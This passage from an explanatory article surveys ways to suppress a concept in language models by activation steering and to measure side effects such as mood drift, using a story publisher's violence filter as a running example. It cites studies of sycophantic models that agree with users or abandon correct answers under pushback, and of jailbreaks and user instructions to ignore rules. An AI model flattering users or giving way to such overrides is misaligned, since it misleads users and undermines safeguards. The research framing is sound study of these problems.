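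People's reasons for choosing a model may have little to do with its advice. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked briefly with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, then picked one to continue with. The sycophantic one was picked by 54.6% of them, compared with the third expected by chance. These people were more likely than those who picked the others to say that it understood them best, but no more likely to say that it gave the most useful advice.

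Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, compared approval with accuracy more directly. They told an objective version of GPT-5.4-mini to put accuracy before agreement, told two others to be mildly or strongly sycophantic, and left a fourth uninstructed. When a simulated user kept pushing for a wrong answer, the objective version was right 81.9% of the time, the uninstructed one 59.6% and the strongly sycophantic one 8.7%. They then randomly assigned one version to each of 200 people who discussed policy questions and 198 who wanted feedback on emails.

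People rated the objective version of the assistant as less respectful and less satisfying than the other three. The sycophantic versions did not rate detectably higher than the uninstructed one, which already agreed with users' stated opinions 71.7% of the time on one test. The quality of the finished emails did not differ significantly across the four versions.

These experiments concern flattery and disagreement. A happy ending in a story is far more innocent, because it misleads nobody about their own conduct. The reply is therefore strong for the publisher as far as enjoyment is concerned. The readers' 58% preference is a good reason to offer cheerful stories but little reason to credit the violence filter, because the publisher could instruct the original model to write happy endings and still provide a sad funeral scene to anyone who wants one.

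## Whether suppression can be made more precise

The publisher could also try a more precise method, which could in principle remove the excess rise of 0.30 that steering causes in its stories' sentiment, but not the unavoidable 0.14. Researchers have tried steering only where the concept appears, correcting the direction, steering during training instead of afterwards, and giving the model instructions.

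### Steering only when the concept is present

Subtracting a violence vector from every activation also changes harmless outputs, such as a lemon cake recipe. In *Steering Without Side Effects*, Stickland, Lyzhov and colleagues (2024) proposed classifying each request and steering only the suspicious ones. They worked with Llama-2-chat-7B and a vector that made it more cautious about harmful requests. One of their classifiers was a probe on the model's activations, which they placed at the lowest layer where it recognised more than 60% of ordinary test questions as safe. The probe could therefore still flag many harmless requests.

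Because of such mistakes, they also trained the model to be less affected by unnecessary steering. They added various steering vectors while the model answered ordinary questions, and adjusted its weights to minimise

average over v of KL(r_v‖p)

Here p is the original model and r_v is the new model with vector v added. On a harmless request, the suppressed model should ideally behave exactly like the original, so this objective penalises every kind of excess shift, including a change of mood. Steering still worked against jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around safety training), even though they look unlike the training questions. Jailbreaks succeeded 44% less often than against the original model, while the score on MT-Bench, a test of conversational helpfulness, fell by 1.5%. Steering against sycophancy also worked better on the retrained model than on the original. The researchers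 measured helpfulness and accuracy, but not whether ordinary answers kept their sentiment or diversity.

Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, put a gate on every token instead of making one decision per request. Applied to subtraction, their formula becomes

h′ = h − g(h) a v, where g(h) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + c))

The gate g runs from 0 (no steering) to 1 (full steering). To find w and c, the researchers trained a classifier to separate the activations of 32 toxic sentences from those of 32 harmless ones.

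In the earlier example of a contaminated violence vector, subtracting 4v raised positivity by 1.26 in every text. If the gate is 0.02 for the recipe and 0.95 for a battle scene, positivity rises by 0.03 in the recipe but still rises by 1.20 in the battle scene.

The table shows the percentage of toxic outputs for three small models. For each method, the researchers chose the steering strength that reduced toxicity most without raising perplexity by more than 5% or lowering a general-knowledge score by more than 3%. CAST is an earlier method that steers either fully or not at all.

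| Method | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 25.5 | 18.5 | 29.4 |
| Difference of averages | 13.7 | 4.5 | 14.2 |
| Difference of averages with the gate | 8.6 | 3.5 | 9.8 |
| CAST | 11.5 | 14.1 | 11.1 |

The gate allowed more suppression for the same loss of quality, as measured by perplexity and test scores. The researchers did not measure sentiment, tone or diversity.

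They also steered a model away from bananas. When the prompt was the opening of a fairy tale about an old man in a forest, plain steering produced a passage about programming, while the gated versions continued the tale even at twice the steering strength. But when the prompt was about a monkey eating bananas, one gated version produced nonsense about a computer file, and another replaced the bananas with cheese. The gate protects text that doesn't contain the concept, but it doesn't improve the effect of steering on text that does. It also lets developers steer harder where the concept is present, and Deshpande and colleagues found that stronger steering generally reduces diversity.

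The gate can also respond to the wrong concept. If the violent examples are gloomier than the harmless ones, the classifier may partly learn to detect gloom. The gate would then open during a peaceful funeral scene, and the steering would brighten it. *GAPS* (Haider, 2026) adds a gate for each number in the activation and changes a number only if its current value is more typical of the unwanted concept. This could reduce the disturbance within a battle scene, but it might still change numbers that carry gloom.

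### Making directions perpendicular

If the engineers know that their violence vector v also contains mood, they can subtract the mood. With m as a mood direction of length 1, the corrected vector is

u = v − (v·m) m

Of all vectors perpendicular to m, u is the closest to v. In the contaminated example, v is (0.949, −0.316) and m is (0, 1), so u is (0.949, 0). Subtracting 4u lowers violence by 3.8 and leaves positivity unchanged, at least at the steered layer.

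Bhandari, Naseem and Nasim (2026), in *Do Personality Traits Interfere?*, tested whether the benefit persists in finished text. They steered two models of about 8 billion parameters each along the Big Five personality traits, then repeated the test after making the five directions perpendicular to one another. A judge model scored each trait from 1 to 5. The table shows the difference in each trait's score between steering Llama-3-8B towards the trait and away from it.

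| Trait steered | Effect on it, original directions | Largest effect on another trait | Effect on it, perpendicular directions | Largest effect on another trait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 3.1 | −3.5 (neuroticism) | 2.9 | −3.0 (neuroticism) |
| Conscientiousness | 2.9 | −2.9 (neuroticism) | 2.9 | +2.6 (agreeableness) |
| Extraversion | 3.0 | −3.1 (neuroticism) | 3.0 | −2.5 (neuroticism) |
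| Agreeableness | 3.3 | +2.8 (conscientiousness) | 3.7 | −3.1 (neuroticism) |
| Neuroticism | 3.1 | −3.1 (agreeableness) | 3.2 | −3.1 (agreeableness) |

Removing all the overlap reduced the largest side effect by an average of only 7% in Llama and 15% in the Mistral model. It also seems to have made the text less fluent, although the fluency scores for the original directions come from an earlier study. Agreeableness and neuroticism are close to what readers would call tone, so this is one of the few tests of a remedy that measured tone.

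The steering was very strong, since the largest possible difference on this scale is 4. Gentler steering might separate the traits better. In *PERSONA* (2026), uncorrected steering of nervousness changed carelessness, a correlated trait, only 18% as much as it changed nervousness. But *Persona Trait Independence in Activation Steering Depends on Framework Design* also found that making directions perpendicular barely changed behaviour. These results fit the asymmetric side effects described earlier, which angles alone cannot explain.

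The correction also requires someone to name the property to protect and find examples of it. *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs* (2026) tried to separate warmth from sycophancy, but hardly any of its training examples were warm without being sycophantic. Developers may overlook a property worth protecting. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) warns that a model steered against flattery may become less likely to change its answer when a user gives a good reason to.

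Xenos and colleagues developed a correction that doesn't require naming each unwanted property. They compare examples of the target concept with examples of other concepts, keep the directions in which the target examples vary, and suppress those they share with the others. Across three models, this beat every other steering method they tested, and improved on the plain difference of averages by up to 151%. The method could remove gloom from a violence vector if gloom also varies among the other examples, but not if gloom appears almost only with violence, because the comparison then can't separate the two. They evaluated how strongly the concept appeared and how good the text was, but not whether the text's mood had changed.

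### What "least disturbance" means

Other methods choose the smallest change that achieves the intended effect, so everything depends on how they measure size. COAST, the method that Nguyen and colleagues built on their definition of collateral damage, looks for a new activation x that minimises

(x − h)ᵀ Σ (x − h), subject to |x| = 1 and d·x = α

The activation h and the target direction d both have length 1. The constraints hold the activation's length fixed and set its component along d to α. "Least disturbance" means the smallest squared change weighted by Σ, the average of hhᵀ over ordinary text. This weighting counts changes more heavily in directions where ordinary activations tend to be large.

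For example, suppose an activation reads 0.6 for violence, 0.8 for positivity and 0 for formality, and engineers want to reduce violence to zero while keeping the activation's length fixed. If they penalize all changes equally, the best result is (0, 1, 0), which raises positivity by 0.2. If they penalize changes in positivity ten times as heavily as changes in formality, the best result is about (0, 0.89, 0.46), which makes the text less cheerful than the first result but more formal. The weighting has moved part of the side effect to formality, and readers may disagree about how large the penalty for changing formality should be.

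Nguyen and colleagues tested COAST by steering four models towards complying with harmful requests, the opposite of suppression. COAST's weighting changed average accuracy by at most 0.33 percentage points compared with a simple rotation that weights all directions equally. It raised the steering success rate in three models, by up to 2.1 points, and lowered it by 0.7 in the fourth. COAST did much better than plain addition, with up to 20% higher accuracy at the same success rate, but the rotation's similar results suggest that most of this gain came from keeping the activation's length fixed. The researchers measured accuracy and perplexity, but not tone or diversity.

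Gaintseva, Stepanov and colleagues (2026), in *MidSteer*, start from LEACE, an existing method for erasing a concept. It looks for a transformation f, consisting of a matrix multiplication and an added constant, that minimises

average of |f(h) − h|², subject to Cov(f(h), C) = 0

C is 1 for text with the concept and 0 for text without it. "Least disturbance" now means changing the activations as little as possible on average over a sample of text. The constraint is that violent and peaceful texts must have the same average activation after the change. Gaintseva and colleagues proved that removing a component, as in the first section, is the best solution if activations average zero and vary equally in every direction.

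Suppose a sentiment reading at this layer matches the scores of the publisher's stories, which average −0.6 for the violent 20% and +0.1 for the rest. LEACE must make the two groups' averages equal while keeping the overall average at −0.04, so both groups end up at −0.04. This makes the peaceful stories slightly gloomier, although ideal removal would leave them alone. An edit that moves activations as little as possible can therefore still move the outputs away from the ideal model's.

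MidSteer replaces one concept with another instead of erasing it. It minimises the same average distance, but with the constraint

Cov(f(h), C₁) = Cov(h, C₂)

If the first concept, C₁, is violence and the second, C₂, is peace, then activations after the change must relate to violence as they originally related to peace. In Llama-2-7B-chat, replacing toxicity with helpfulness lowered a toxicity score from 0.371 to 0.281, while plain steering at the highest strength shown gave a score of 0.380.

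The researchers also tested sarcasm, creativity, politeness and mathematics, which comes closer to measuring tone than most evaluations do. They prompted the model for each property, and a judge model rated how strongly it appeared from 0 to 10. The average was 8.46 for the original model, 8.48 with MidSteer and 3.11 with the strongest plain steering. This test shows whether the model can still be sarcastic when asked, but not whether it has become sarcastic when it wasn't asked to be, for example in a lemon cake recipe.

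In SDXL, an image model, replacing violence with peace reduced the violence score from 99.6 to 6.0. The average score for sadness, calm, anger and nature barely changed, falling from 51.5 to 51.0. Yet the Fréchet distance between the steered and original pictures was 134.6, compared with 122.2 for the strongest plain steering, so the pictures had changed in ways that the concept scores did not measure. A publisher that chose "peace" as the replacement would also be asking for a change of mood, so it would need a different replacement if it wanted stories with danger but no bloodshed.

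### Steering during training

Developers can also use preventative steering, in which they add the vector for an unwanted trait during fine-tuning and remove it before anyone uses the model. Since the vector already supplies the trait during training, the weights don't need to change as much to produce it.

Chen and Arditi (2025), in *Follow-up experiments on preventative steering*, trained Qwen2.5-7B on 1,000 facts newer than its original training data. This also made the model hallucinate, or invent facts, more often. Chen and Arditi compared steering against hallucination during training with steering against it at run time, each at the strength that returned hallucination to its original level.

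| | Correct answers about the new facts |
|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 6% |
| After fine-tuning | 93% |
| After fine-tuning, with run-time steering | 37% |
| After fine-tuning with preventative steering | 79% |

Run-time steering also damaged general knowledge, while preventative steering preserved it. Preventative steering is clearly better here, though it still reduced recall by 14 points. The evaluation did not cover the mood or variety of the answers.

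Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) found a much larger side effect in a later audit, *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*. They fine-tuned three models on data that encourages hallucination, using increasing amounts of preventative steering. As they increased the steering, the share of successful attacks on a safety test fell from 61% to 22% in Llama-3.1-8B, from 72% to 4% in Qwen2.5-7B and from 91% to 6% in Qwen2.5-14B. Hallucination, the steering's target, remained at 70% or more on the researchers' scale. General-knowledge scores varied by no more than 2.1 points and coherence hardly changed, so the usual checks would have missed the shift.

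More refusal of harmful requests is a welcome side effect. The hallucination data seems to have weakened refusal, so part of the increase may come from the steering preventing some of that damage. Steering against sycophancy had smaller and less consistent effects. In Llama, successful attacks rose from 8.2% to 11.9% on one test, while compliance with unsafe prompts fell on another. Each result comes from a single run, and the audit covered safety but not sentiment or diversity.

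Preventative steering might also overcorrect. When Chen and Arditi used it with ordinary medical data, sycophancy fell to nearly zero, lower than in the model fine-tuned without steering. Training presumably changed the weights to offset the added vector, and the change remained after the vector was removed. If the publisher's vector represented gloom as well as violence, training might offset both, which would again make the stories too cheerful.

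### Asking the model to leave something out

Instructing a model to avoid a concept doesn't require a steering vector, so there are no examples that could contaminate one. Instructions can also work better than steering. Wu and colleagues compared the two on four Gemma models with 2 to 27 billion parameters, using prompts that invited the concept. They rated each response from 0 to 2 on the concept's absence, relevance to the request, and fluency. The suppression score is the harmonic mean of these ratings, which falls sharply if any one of them is low. In the largest model, instructions scored 1.258 and the best steering vector scored 1.031. Instructions also scored higher in the other three models.

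Instructions did much worse when users told the model to ignore them. In a separate test with 20 rules, the largest model scored 0.275 with instructions and 0.734 with steering under this kind of attack. Larger models are better at following instructions, including instructions to disregard earlier ones.

*On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (2026) reached a different conclusion even about ordinary prompts, finding instructions better than steering at adding a concept but worse at removing one. The two studies used different models and scoring methods, so neither settles which approach a developer should choose. Both scored the concept, fluency and instruction-following, so a needlessly cheerful story could still get full marks on all three.

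Telling a model to avoid a concept also puts that concept into its input. Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026), in *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*, tested the consequences with 17 concepts, including knives, self-harm and white bears. For example, they asked Llama-3.1-8B to describe an arctic environment, with or without an instruction not to mention white bears. The paper's title refers to the psychological finding that people told not to think of a white bear tend to think of one.

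The forbidden words appeared in none of the answers written with the instruction to avoid them, compared with 10% of those written without it. But the answers written with the instruction were slightly closer in meaning to the forbidden concept, by 0.012 in similarity (d = 0.23, or a little under a quarter of a standard deviation). An instruction that described the concept without naming it had the same average effect, so naming the concept can't be the whole explanation.

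The trace is small, but the comparison with ordinary answers may understate it, because 10% of those answers mention the concept. Ideal removal would discard them too, which would probably make the rest less similar to the concept. When the researchers told models not to mention self-harm, the answers often moved towards crisis management, safety planning and psychiatric care. The publisher's stories could likewise have no knife fights but more guards and hospitals. After an instruction not to mention the concept, probes also detected it in the model's activations more readily than when the prompt left it out, but less readily than when the prompt asked for it, so the model did not show the full white bear effect.

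Similarity in meaning measures drift better than fluency does, but it doesn't distinguish a grim hospital scene from a hopeful one, and the study didn't measure sentiment or diversity. Instructions can change tone, as when telling a model to "be concise" made its responses less expert.

### What each remedy could remove

An excess shift can come from contaminated examples, overlapping directions, or how later layers process the change. The table shows which of these causes each remedy could in principle address.

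| Remedy | Contaminated examples | Overlapping directions | Later layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gate | Only where it stays closed | Only where it stays closed | Only where it stays closed |
| Perpendicular directions | Yes, for named properties | Yes, for named properties | No |
| Least-disturbance methods | No | Partly | No |
| Preventative steering | No | No | No guarantee |
| Instructions | Not applicable | No | No |
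| Training steered outputs to match the original's | Yes, on harmless prompts | Yes, on harmless prompts | Yes, on harmless prompts |

The training that Stickland and colleagues used, shown in the last row, can address all three causes because it compares outputs, which already include the effects of later layers. The other corrections work on activations or prompts, and would require predicting those effects. A gate avoids the problem in the lemon cake recipe by doing almost nothing there, but all three causes remain in a battle scene.

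For the battle scene, training can directly target the original model's non-violent continuations. Kim and colleagues' experiment with happy endings suggests that such training can preserve variety. However, that experiment added a concept, and the same method might work less well for suppressing violence.

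## How to measure behavioural drift

Most tests of these remedies covered fluency and general knowledge but not mood, so the publisher would have to run its own checks for cheerful drift. SteeringSafety, a benchmark from Siu and colleagues, is a useful starting point. Its 2026 version has 18 datasets in nine areas, including refusal, bias, hallucination, reasoning, moral and political judgement, and social behaviours such as sycophancy. The researchers used five methods to steer three open models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, targeting one area at a time and measuring the changes in all the others.

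### A single score for side effects

To summarise those changes, Siu and colleagues compute an entanglement score:

E = √[ (1/n) Σ (y′_d − y_d)² ]

Here y_d is the original model's score on dataset d, y′_d is the steered model's score, and the sum covers the n datasets outside the steered area.

Squaring prevents rises and falls from cancelling. If three scores change by +6, −6 and 0 points, the average change is zero, but E is √(72/3), or 4.9. Squaring also gives more weight to a large change in a single score. Changes of 12, 0 and 0 points have the same average size as changes of 6, −6 and 0, but give an E of 6.9.

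Because E can't be negative, random variation always pushes it up. Suppose each dataset has 200 questions and the original model has an even chance of passing each one. If we ran that model twice with fresh random draws, its score on each dataset would typically change by about 5 points, so E would be about 5 even with no change to the model. Comparing two runs of the original model shows how much of E is noise. E also includes any unavoidable shift, because its baseline is the original model. To measure excess shift, y_d would have to come from the closest model without the concept.

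Entanglement was highest for social behaviours and for moral and political judgement, whichever area the researchers steered. It exceeded 10 points in Llama-3.1-8B and reached about 5 in the other two models. Entanglement for reasoning stayed below 2 points throughout, so a developer who reran only the reasoning tests would have concluded that steering had changed very little.

Only some of these experiments suppressed something harmful. The refusal experiments made the models more harmful by removing their tendency to refuse. The researchers didn't test strengthening refusal because that is known to make models refuse everything, and because the unsteered models already complied with fewer than 5% of harmful requests. The experiments on bias and hallucination are closer to the publisher's case. Steering against bias closed less than 20% of the gap to a perfect score, yet it changed how often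 Gemma and Qwen hallucinated. Steering against hallucination shifted political answers, with effects ranging from 28% to the left to 25% to the right, depending on the model.

The benchmark has no measure of sentiment or diversity, and its answers are only 64 tokens long.

### Equal suppression, not equal strength

Two methods with the same steering strength may suppress violence by very different amounts, because activations are larger in some layers and models than in others. If one method removes half the violence and another removes nearly all of it, the first will probably have fewer side effects, but that doesn't make it the better method.

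Dividing the intended effect by the side effects doesn't solve this. A method that removes 1 point of violence with 0.1 points of drift has a ratio of 10, while one that removes 20 points with 4 points of drift has a ratio of 5. The first method scores twice as high but leaves almost all the violence in place. Siu and colleagues report such a ratio, and the method that scored best on it for reducing bias in Gemma and Qwen had only a small effect on bias.

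Methods are best compared at the same level of suppression, by running each at several strengths and plotting its side effects against the intended effect. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, did this for 23 methods on two Gemma models with 2 and 9 billion parameters, although they added concepts instead of suppressing them. They plotted how strongly the concept appeared, on a scale from 0 to 2, against the average loss on eleven other measures, including fluency, mathematics, bias and truthfulness. Side effects generally grew with the intended effect. Any steering method that made the concept appear more strongly than a written prompt did also caused more side effects. One trained method, for example, scored higher than the prompt on the usual benchmark but lost its advantage once the researchers counted a wider range of side effects.

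Their average treats improvements as negative losses, so a gain in truthfulness can offset a loss of fluency. The entanglement score avoids this problem. Weak steering did improve some of the other measures, and reversing the steering direction eliminated those gains or turned them into losses.

Equal suppression also matters because the unavoidable shift depends on how much of the concept remains. Among all models that still produce violence in a share t of their stories, the closest to the original keeps the violent stories in their original proportions to one another, and does the same for the peaceful ones. Its average sentiment is therefore

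t × (−0.6) + (1 − t) × 0.1

using the averages for the publisher's stories. This gives +0.03 if 10% of the stories are still violent and +0.086 if 2% are, compared with +0.1 for complete removal. A method that leaves more violence in place should raise sentiment less. In practice, the publisher can avoid this calculation by comparing only the peaceful stories from each model, prompt by prompt.

### How far a model can be steered

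A developer also has to choose one strength. *How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026) proposes fixing a limit on side effects in advance, then choosing the setting with the largest intended effect within that limit. Raj tested this on four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, steering seven behaviours, including sycophancy and refusal, up and down. The limit was a loss of 1, 3 or 5 percentage points on any of three tests of knowledge and reasoning. A setting passed only if the lower end of its 95% confidence interval was within the limit. If no setting passed, the rule left the model unsteered.

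Raj then froze each choice and tested it on new questions. There were 56 combinations of model, behaviour and direction.

| Allowed loss | Combinations with any steering | Still effective and within the limit on new questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 24 | 9 (37.5%) |
| 3 points | 55 | 40 (72.7%) |
| 5 points | 56 | 43 (76.8%) |

The intended effects were almost the same on the new questions, so the failures came mainly from the limit on losses. Choosing the strongest setting that passes favours settings that did well by luck on the questions used to choose them. Raj adds that some of the failures at 1 point may reflect wide confidence intervals rather than real losses. Either way, the publisher needs one set of prompts to choose a strength and another to judge the result.

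The limit also didn't protect abilities that its tests didn't cover. At the 3-point limit, accuracy on school mathematics problems fell by 10 points on average, and perplexity on ordinary text rose by 6.6%. Multiple-choice results didn't always carry over to written answers. Steering against hallucination and steering towards it both raised the hallucination score of written answers, from 1.86 to about 2.08 on a 0–4 scale.

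Raj's rule limited losses of ability, but it also works for drift if the measures include mood and variety. The publisher would then need an upper limit as well as a lower one, because a story can become too cheerful or too gloomy.

### Prompts that should not change

The lemon cake recipe remains the cleanest test of drift, but the publisher needs a set of such prompts that covers its users' requests and languages. Yang and colleagues chose steering strengths on English prompts, then tested the smaller Gemma model in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. The concept usually appeared about as strongly as in English, but with 11 of 13 methods the answers lost more relevance than they had in English. With the difference-of-averages method, the loss of fluency rose from 0.26 to 0.58 on a two-point scale. A publisher that tested only in English could miss much of the damage to its Spanish stories.

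Another way to isolate a side effect is to request a change in one property and measure another that the request didn't mention. *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation* (2025) asked language models to make texts harder to read. The request didn't mention formality, but the texts also became more formal. This design works for instructions as well as steering vectors, so the publisher could use it to test "do not describe violence".

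### Random directions as controls

A comparison with random directions, which Ong and colleagues also used, can show whether a recipe became more cheerful because of the violence vector or because any disturbance of that size would have that effect. The comparison is fair only if the random directions disturb the model as much as the violence vector does.

Matching their length is not enough. In *Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery* (2026), the researchers steered a model with 1.5 billion parameters and measured how far its token probabilities moved, using KL divergence. At every strength they tried, the learned direction moved the probabilities about 1.7 to 1.9 times as far as the matched random directions. Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *SteerCheck*, explain why with an approximation for small changes:

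KL ≈ ½ c² vᵀFv

Here v is a direction of length 1, c is the steering strength, and F is a matrix that describes how sensitive the model's output is to changes in each direction. Two vectors of the same length can have very different values of vᵀFv. The formula implies that doubling the strength quadruples the divergence. In the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the divergence rose from 0.076 at a strength of 20 to 0.303 at 40, which fits this closely.

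Luo and colleagues therefore adjust the strength of each random direction until it causes the same divergence as the real vector on a set of neutral prompts. Every direction then changes unrelated text by the same total amount, so the comparison shows what kind of change each one causes. They used this to test whether a vector's intended effect was specific to its concept, but the publisher could use it to measure drift. About half the random directions would make a recipe more cheerful and half would make it gloomier, so it is more useful to compare the size of the violence vector's shift with the spread of the random shifts than with their average.

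Shuffling the labels of the examples can give a misleading comparison, because the resulting vector may still contain the concept. For each pair of examples, researchers toss a coin to decide which one counts as showing the concept, then average the differences as usual. When Luo and colleagues did this 320 times for a vector against sycophancy in Qwen3-14B, a quarter of the shuffled vectors had a cosine above 0.5 with the real one. The coin tosses leave a small imbalance along the original direction, and rescaling the vector to full strength enlarges it. Adding more examples doesn't help, because the imbalance and the rest of the vector shrink at the same rate. If the publisher shuffled its violent and peaceful examples, many of the resulting vectors would still contain violence and gloom, so a change of mood under those vectors would not show that an arbitrary disturbance would have the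 same effect.

The number of controls also limits how small the p-value can be. With 20 random directions, a one-sided comparison can't give a p-value below 1/21, or about 0.048, even if the real vector has a larger effect than all of them.

### Testing for no change

A developer may find no statistically significant drift simply because the test was too small. In Raj's mathematics test, accuracy fell by 10 points on average across 56 steered settings, but the confidence interval included zero in 42 of them. A developer who treated "not significant" as "no change" would have cleared those 42 settings. Each setting had only 64 questions. With a test that small, if steering changed a quarter of the answers, some for the better and some for the worse, the 95% interval would extend about 12 points either way.

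An equivalence test starts from the assumption that behaviour has changed by a meaningful amount, whereas an ordinary significance test starts from the assumption that it has not changed. The developer first chooses a margin, the largest change that would be too small to matter. The model passes only if the data rule out a larger change in either direction. The usual procedure tests each side at the 5% level, which is the same as requiring the whole 90% confidence interval to lie within the margin.

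Suppose the publisher chooses a margin of 0.05 for the sentiment of recipes and measures a rise of 0.02.

| Standard error | 90% interval | Significant drift? | Within the margin? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.030 | −0.029 to 0.069 | No | Not shown |
| 0.015 | −0.005 to 0.045 | No | Yes |
| 0.005 | 0.012 to 0.028 | Yes | Yes |

The smallest test, in the top row, shows no significant change but can't rule out a rise of 0.069. The largest shows a change that is certainly both real and too small to matter. Raj's rule for losses of ability is a one-sided version of this test.

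The publisher has to fix the margin before seeing the results, because otherwise it could always choose one that its model passes. It can, for example, set the margin by showing readers pairs of recipes with known differences in sentiment and finding the smallest difference they notice.

If the model has to pass an equivalence test for every property, the publisher doesn't need to make each test stricter as the list of properties grows. A model that drifts too far on any property has at most a 5% chance of passing that property's test, and so at most a 5% chance of passing them all. But with more tests, a good model is more likely to fail at least one by chance, so a longer list needs more prompts. If the publisher instead searches a long list for signs of drift, it has to control false alarms, as Ong and colleagues did for their 67 behaviours.

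### Many answers to one prompt

Ten stories from the same prompt contain less information than ten stories from different prompts. If m is the number of answers per prompt and ρ is the correlation between answers to the same prompt, then N answers are worth about

N / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

independent ones. With ten stories for each of 200 prompts and a correlation of 0.5, the publisher's 2,000 stories are worth only 364. Treating them as 2,000 would make the confidence intervals less than half as wide as they should be, and the model could pass an equivalence test that it ought to fail.

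Aamir and Bin Adil (2026), in *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs*, compute confidence intervals by resampling whole questions. They draw a random set of questions with replacement, keep every answer to each, and recompute the result. They repeat this 2,000 times and take the interval from the spread of the results. The same method works for sentiment, diversity or any other measure.

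They studied how often two models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters abandon a correct answer when a user objects. They looked for a direction in the activations that would predict this, and their results show how badly repeated questions can mislead. They scored each direction by AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random answer of one kind above a random answer of the other. Guessing scores 0.5. When they tested a direction on the same data they had used to find it, it scored 0.81 in an early sample from the Qwen model and 0.71 in the Llama model. When they held out whole questions, the best directions in the full data scored only 0.58 in Qwen and 0.55 in Llama, and the Llama score was no better than with shuffled labels.

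A null result like this could also come from a method that can't detect differences. Aamir and Bin Adil therefore ran the same procedure on a difference they knew existed, whether the user had objected at all, and it scored a perfect 1.0. The publisher needs a similar positive control. If its measures can't detect a change in a model it has told to write cheerfully, then finding no drift in the steered model isn't evidence that there is none.

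### Beneath the averages

An overall average can hide changes that matter to particular users. Averaged over all objections, the two models Aamir and Bin Adil tested changed their answers at almost the same rate, 42% and 43%. But "Are you sure?" changed Qwen's answer more often than an emotional appeal did (50% against 38%), while the appeal changed Llama's answer more often (52% against 38%).

An average score can also make steering appear to work when it is mainly suppressing unrelated outputs. In *The Necessity for Intervention Fidelity*, Raedler, Li and colleagues steered models against social stereotypes. In models without fine-tuning, the steering suppressed stereotyped outputs. In fine-tuned models, it mainly suppressed outputs unrelated to the stereotypes, which the overall scores did not reveal. They suspect that fine-tuning had entangled unrelated behaviours with the target.

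The publisher can guard against both problems by reporting results for each kind of prompt separately and checking which outputs became rarer. For example, if suppressing violence also removed funerals, the figure for violence will not show it.

### Changes that nobody listed

All the measures so far require somebody to think of which behaviours to check. Ong and colleagues measured 67 behaviours and still left out sentiment and flattery. An alternative is to give a language model outputs from the generative model before and after suppression and ask how they differ.

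*Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues, 2026) adds a safeguard against invented differences. The researchers group prompts by topic and collect answers from the original and altered models. For each group, one language model reads about 20 pairs of answers and proposes a difference in plain words. Another then reads new, unlabelled answers and uses the description to score which of the two models probably wrote each one. The researchers keep a description only if these scores separate the two models better than chance, after correcting for the number of descriptions tested.

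The method was first tested on a Gemini model secretly instructed to adopt one of 36 personas. It recovered the persona in every run, using only prompts written for other personas. It was then applied to three real changes, one of which was an edit of ten facts in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. A yes-or-no personality test showed almost no change, but the open-ended comparison found that the edited model kept drifting towards Albania, Belarus and the Soviet Union. One of the edits had concerned Tirana, the Albanian capital, but a list of behaviours to check, written in advance, would be unlikely to include Albania.

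The closest case to suppression was a Llama 2 model that other researchers had trained to forget Harry Potter. On 135 groups of questions about personality and values, the method found no differences that passed the check. It found about ten on 50 groups of prompts that asked the model to continue a text about a person or other subject. The altered model left more answers incomplete, got more facts wrong and wrote more vaguely. These differences were slight, with an AUROC of at most 0.644, but they affected subjects unrelated to Harry Potter.

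The method found several differences on the text continuations but none on the personality questions, so its findings depend heavily on the prompts. It can also miss rare failures. Its descriptions often combine several differences, and a description that helps tell two models apart may still be partly wrong. Each description costs about nine cents.

The publisher can use a fixed list of measures to get effect sizes, which it can compare between methods and test against a margin. It can use an open-ended comparison to find candidates for that list. This comparison should be between the steered stories and the original model's peaceful ones, so that it doesn't just show that the violence has gone. If it shows more guards and hospitals in the steered stories, the publisher can count both on fresh prompts.

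### Judges and readers

A protocol of this size needs automatic scoring, and automatic scores can be badly wrong. Aamir and Bin Adil first checked whether each reply contained the correct answer. This check wrongly passed replies such as "You're right, it's not Mars, it's Venus", which mention the correct answer while abandoning it. Its estimates of how often the models gave way were 18 and 24 points lower than those from a judge model. The judge's first results were also wrong, because the program that read its verdicts searched for "CORRECT" and found it inside "INCORRECT". Aamir and Bin Adil noticed this error only because a very small model was scored as answering every question correctly, which was impossible.

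Judge models also make mistakes. Luo and colleagues compared an automatic judge with three human raters and rejected it because its agreement with them was only 0.562 on a measure where 1 is perfect. Such errors can make drift look smaller than it is. Suppose a judge correctly flags 80% of needlessly happy endings but also flags 30% of other endings. If the true share of needlessly happy endings is x, the judge flags a share of 0.3 + 0.5x, so a real rise of 10 points appears as 5. A poor judge therefore makes an equivalence test easier to pass. The publisher should have people label a few hundred answers from each model, check that the judge's error rates are similar for both models, and correct for its errors.

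Human raters also need clear, separate questions, because a reader who enjoyed the picnic may rate everything about the story more highly, including its safety. *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* used separate questions for toxicity, fluency and whether the text stayed on topic. The publisher could ask whether a story contains violence unsuitable for a ten-year-old, how cheerful it is, and whether it delivers what the prompt asked for. Giving each question to different readers would keep one answer from influencing another. Another group could say which story they prefer, although the separate ratings can't by themselves prove that tone caused the preference.

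### A protocol for the publisher

The publisher could start with these four sets of prompts:

- 800 requests unrelated to violence, such as recipes, thank-you letters and explanations of the tides
- 800 story prompts that allow violence but don't require it, such as "A sailor comes home after ten years"
- 400 messages like the one about the whale, half with a true claim and half with a false one
- 100 prompts that demand violence, each with a written description of what should appear instead

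It should keep these separate from a smaller collection used only to choose the steering strength. There, it would pick the weakest strength that reduces violence to about 1% of stories, then change nothing further.

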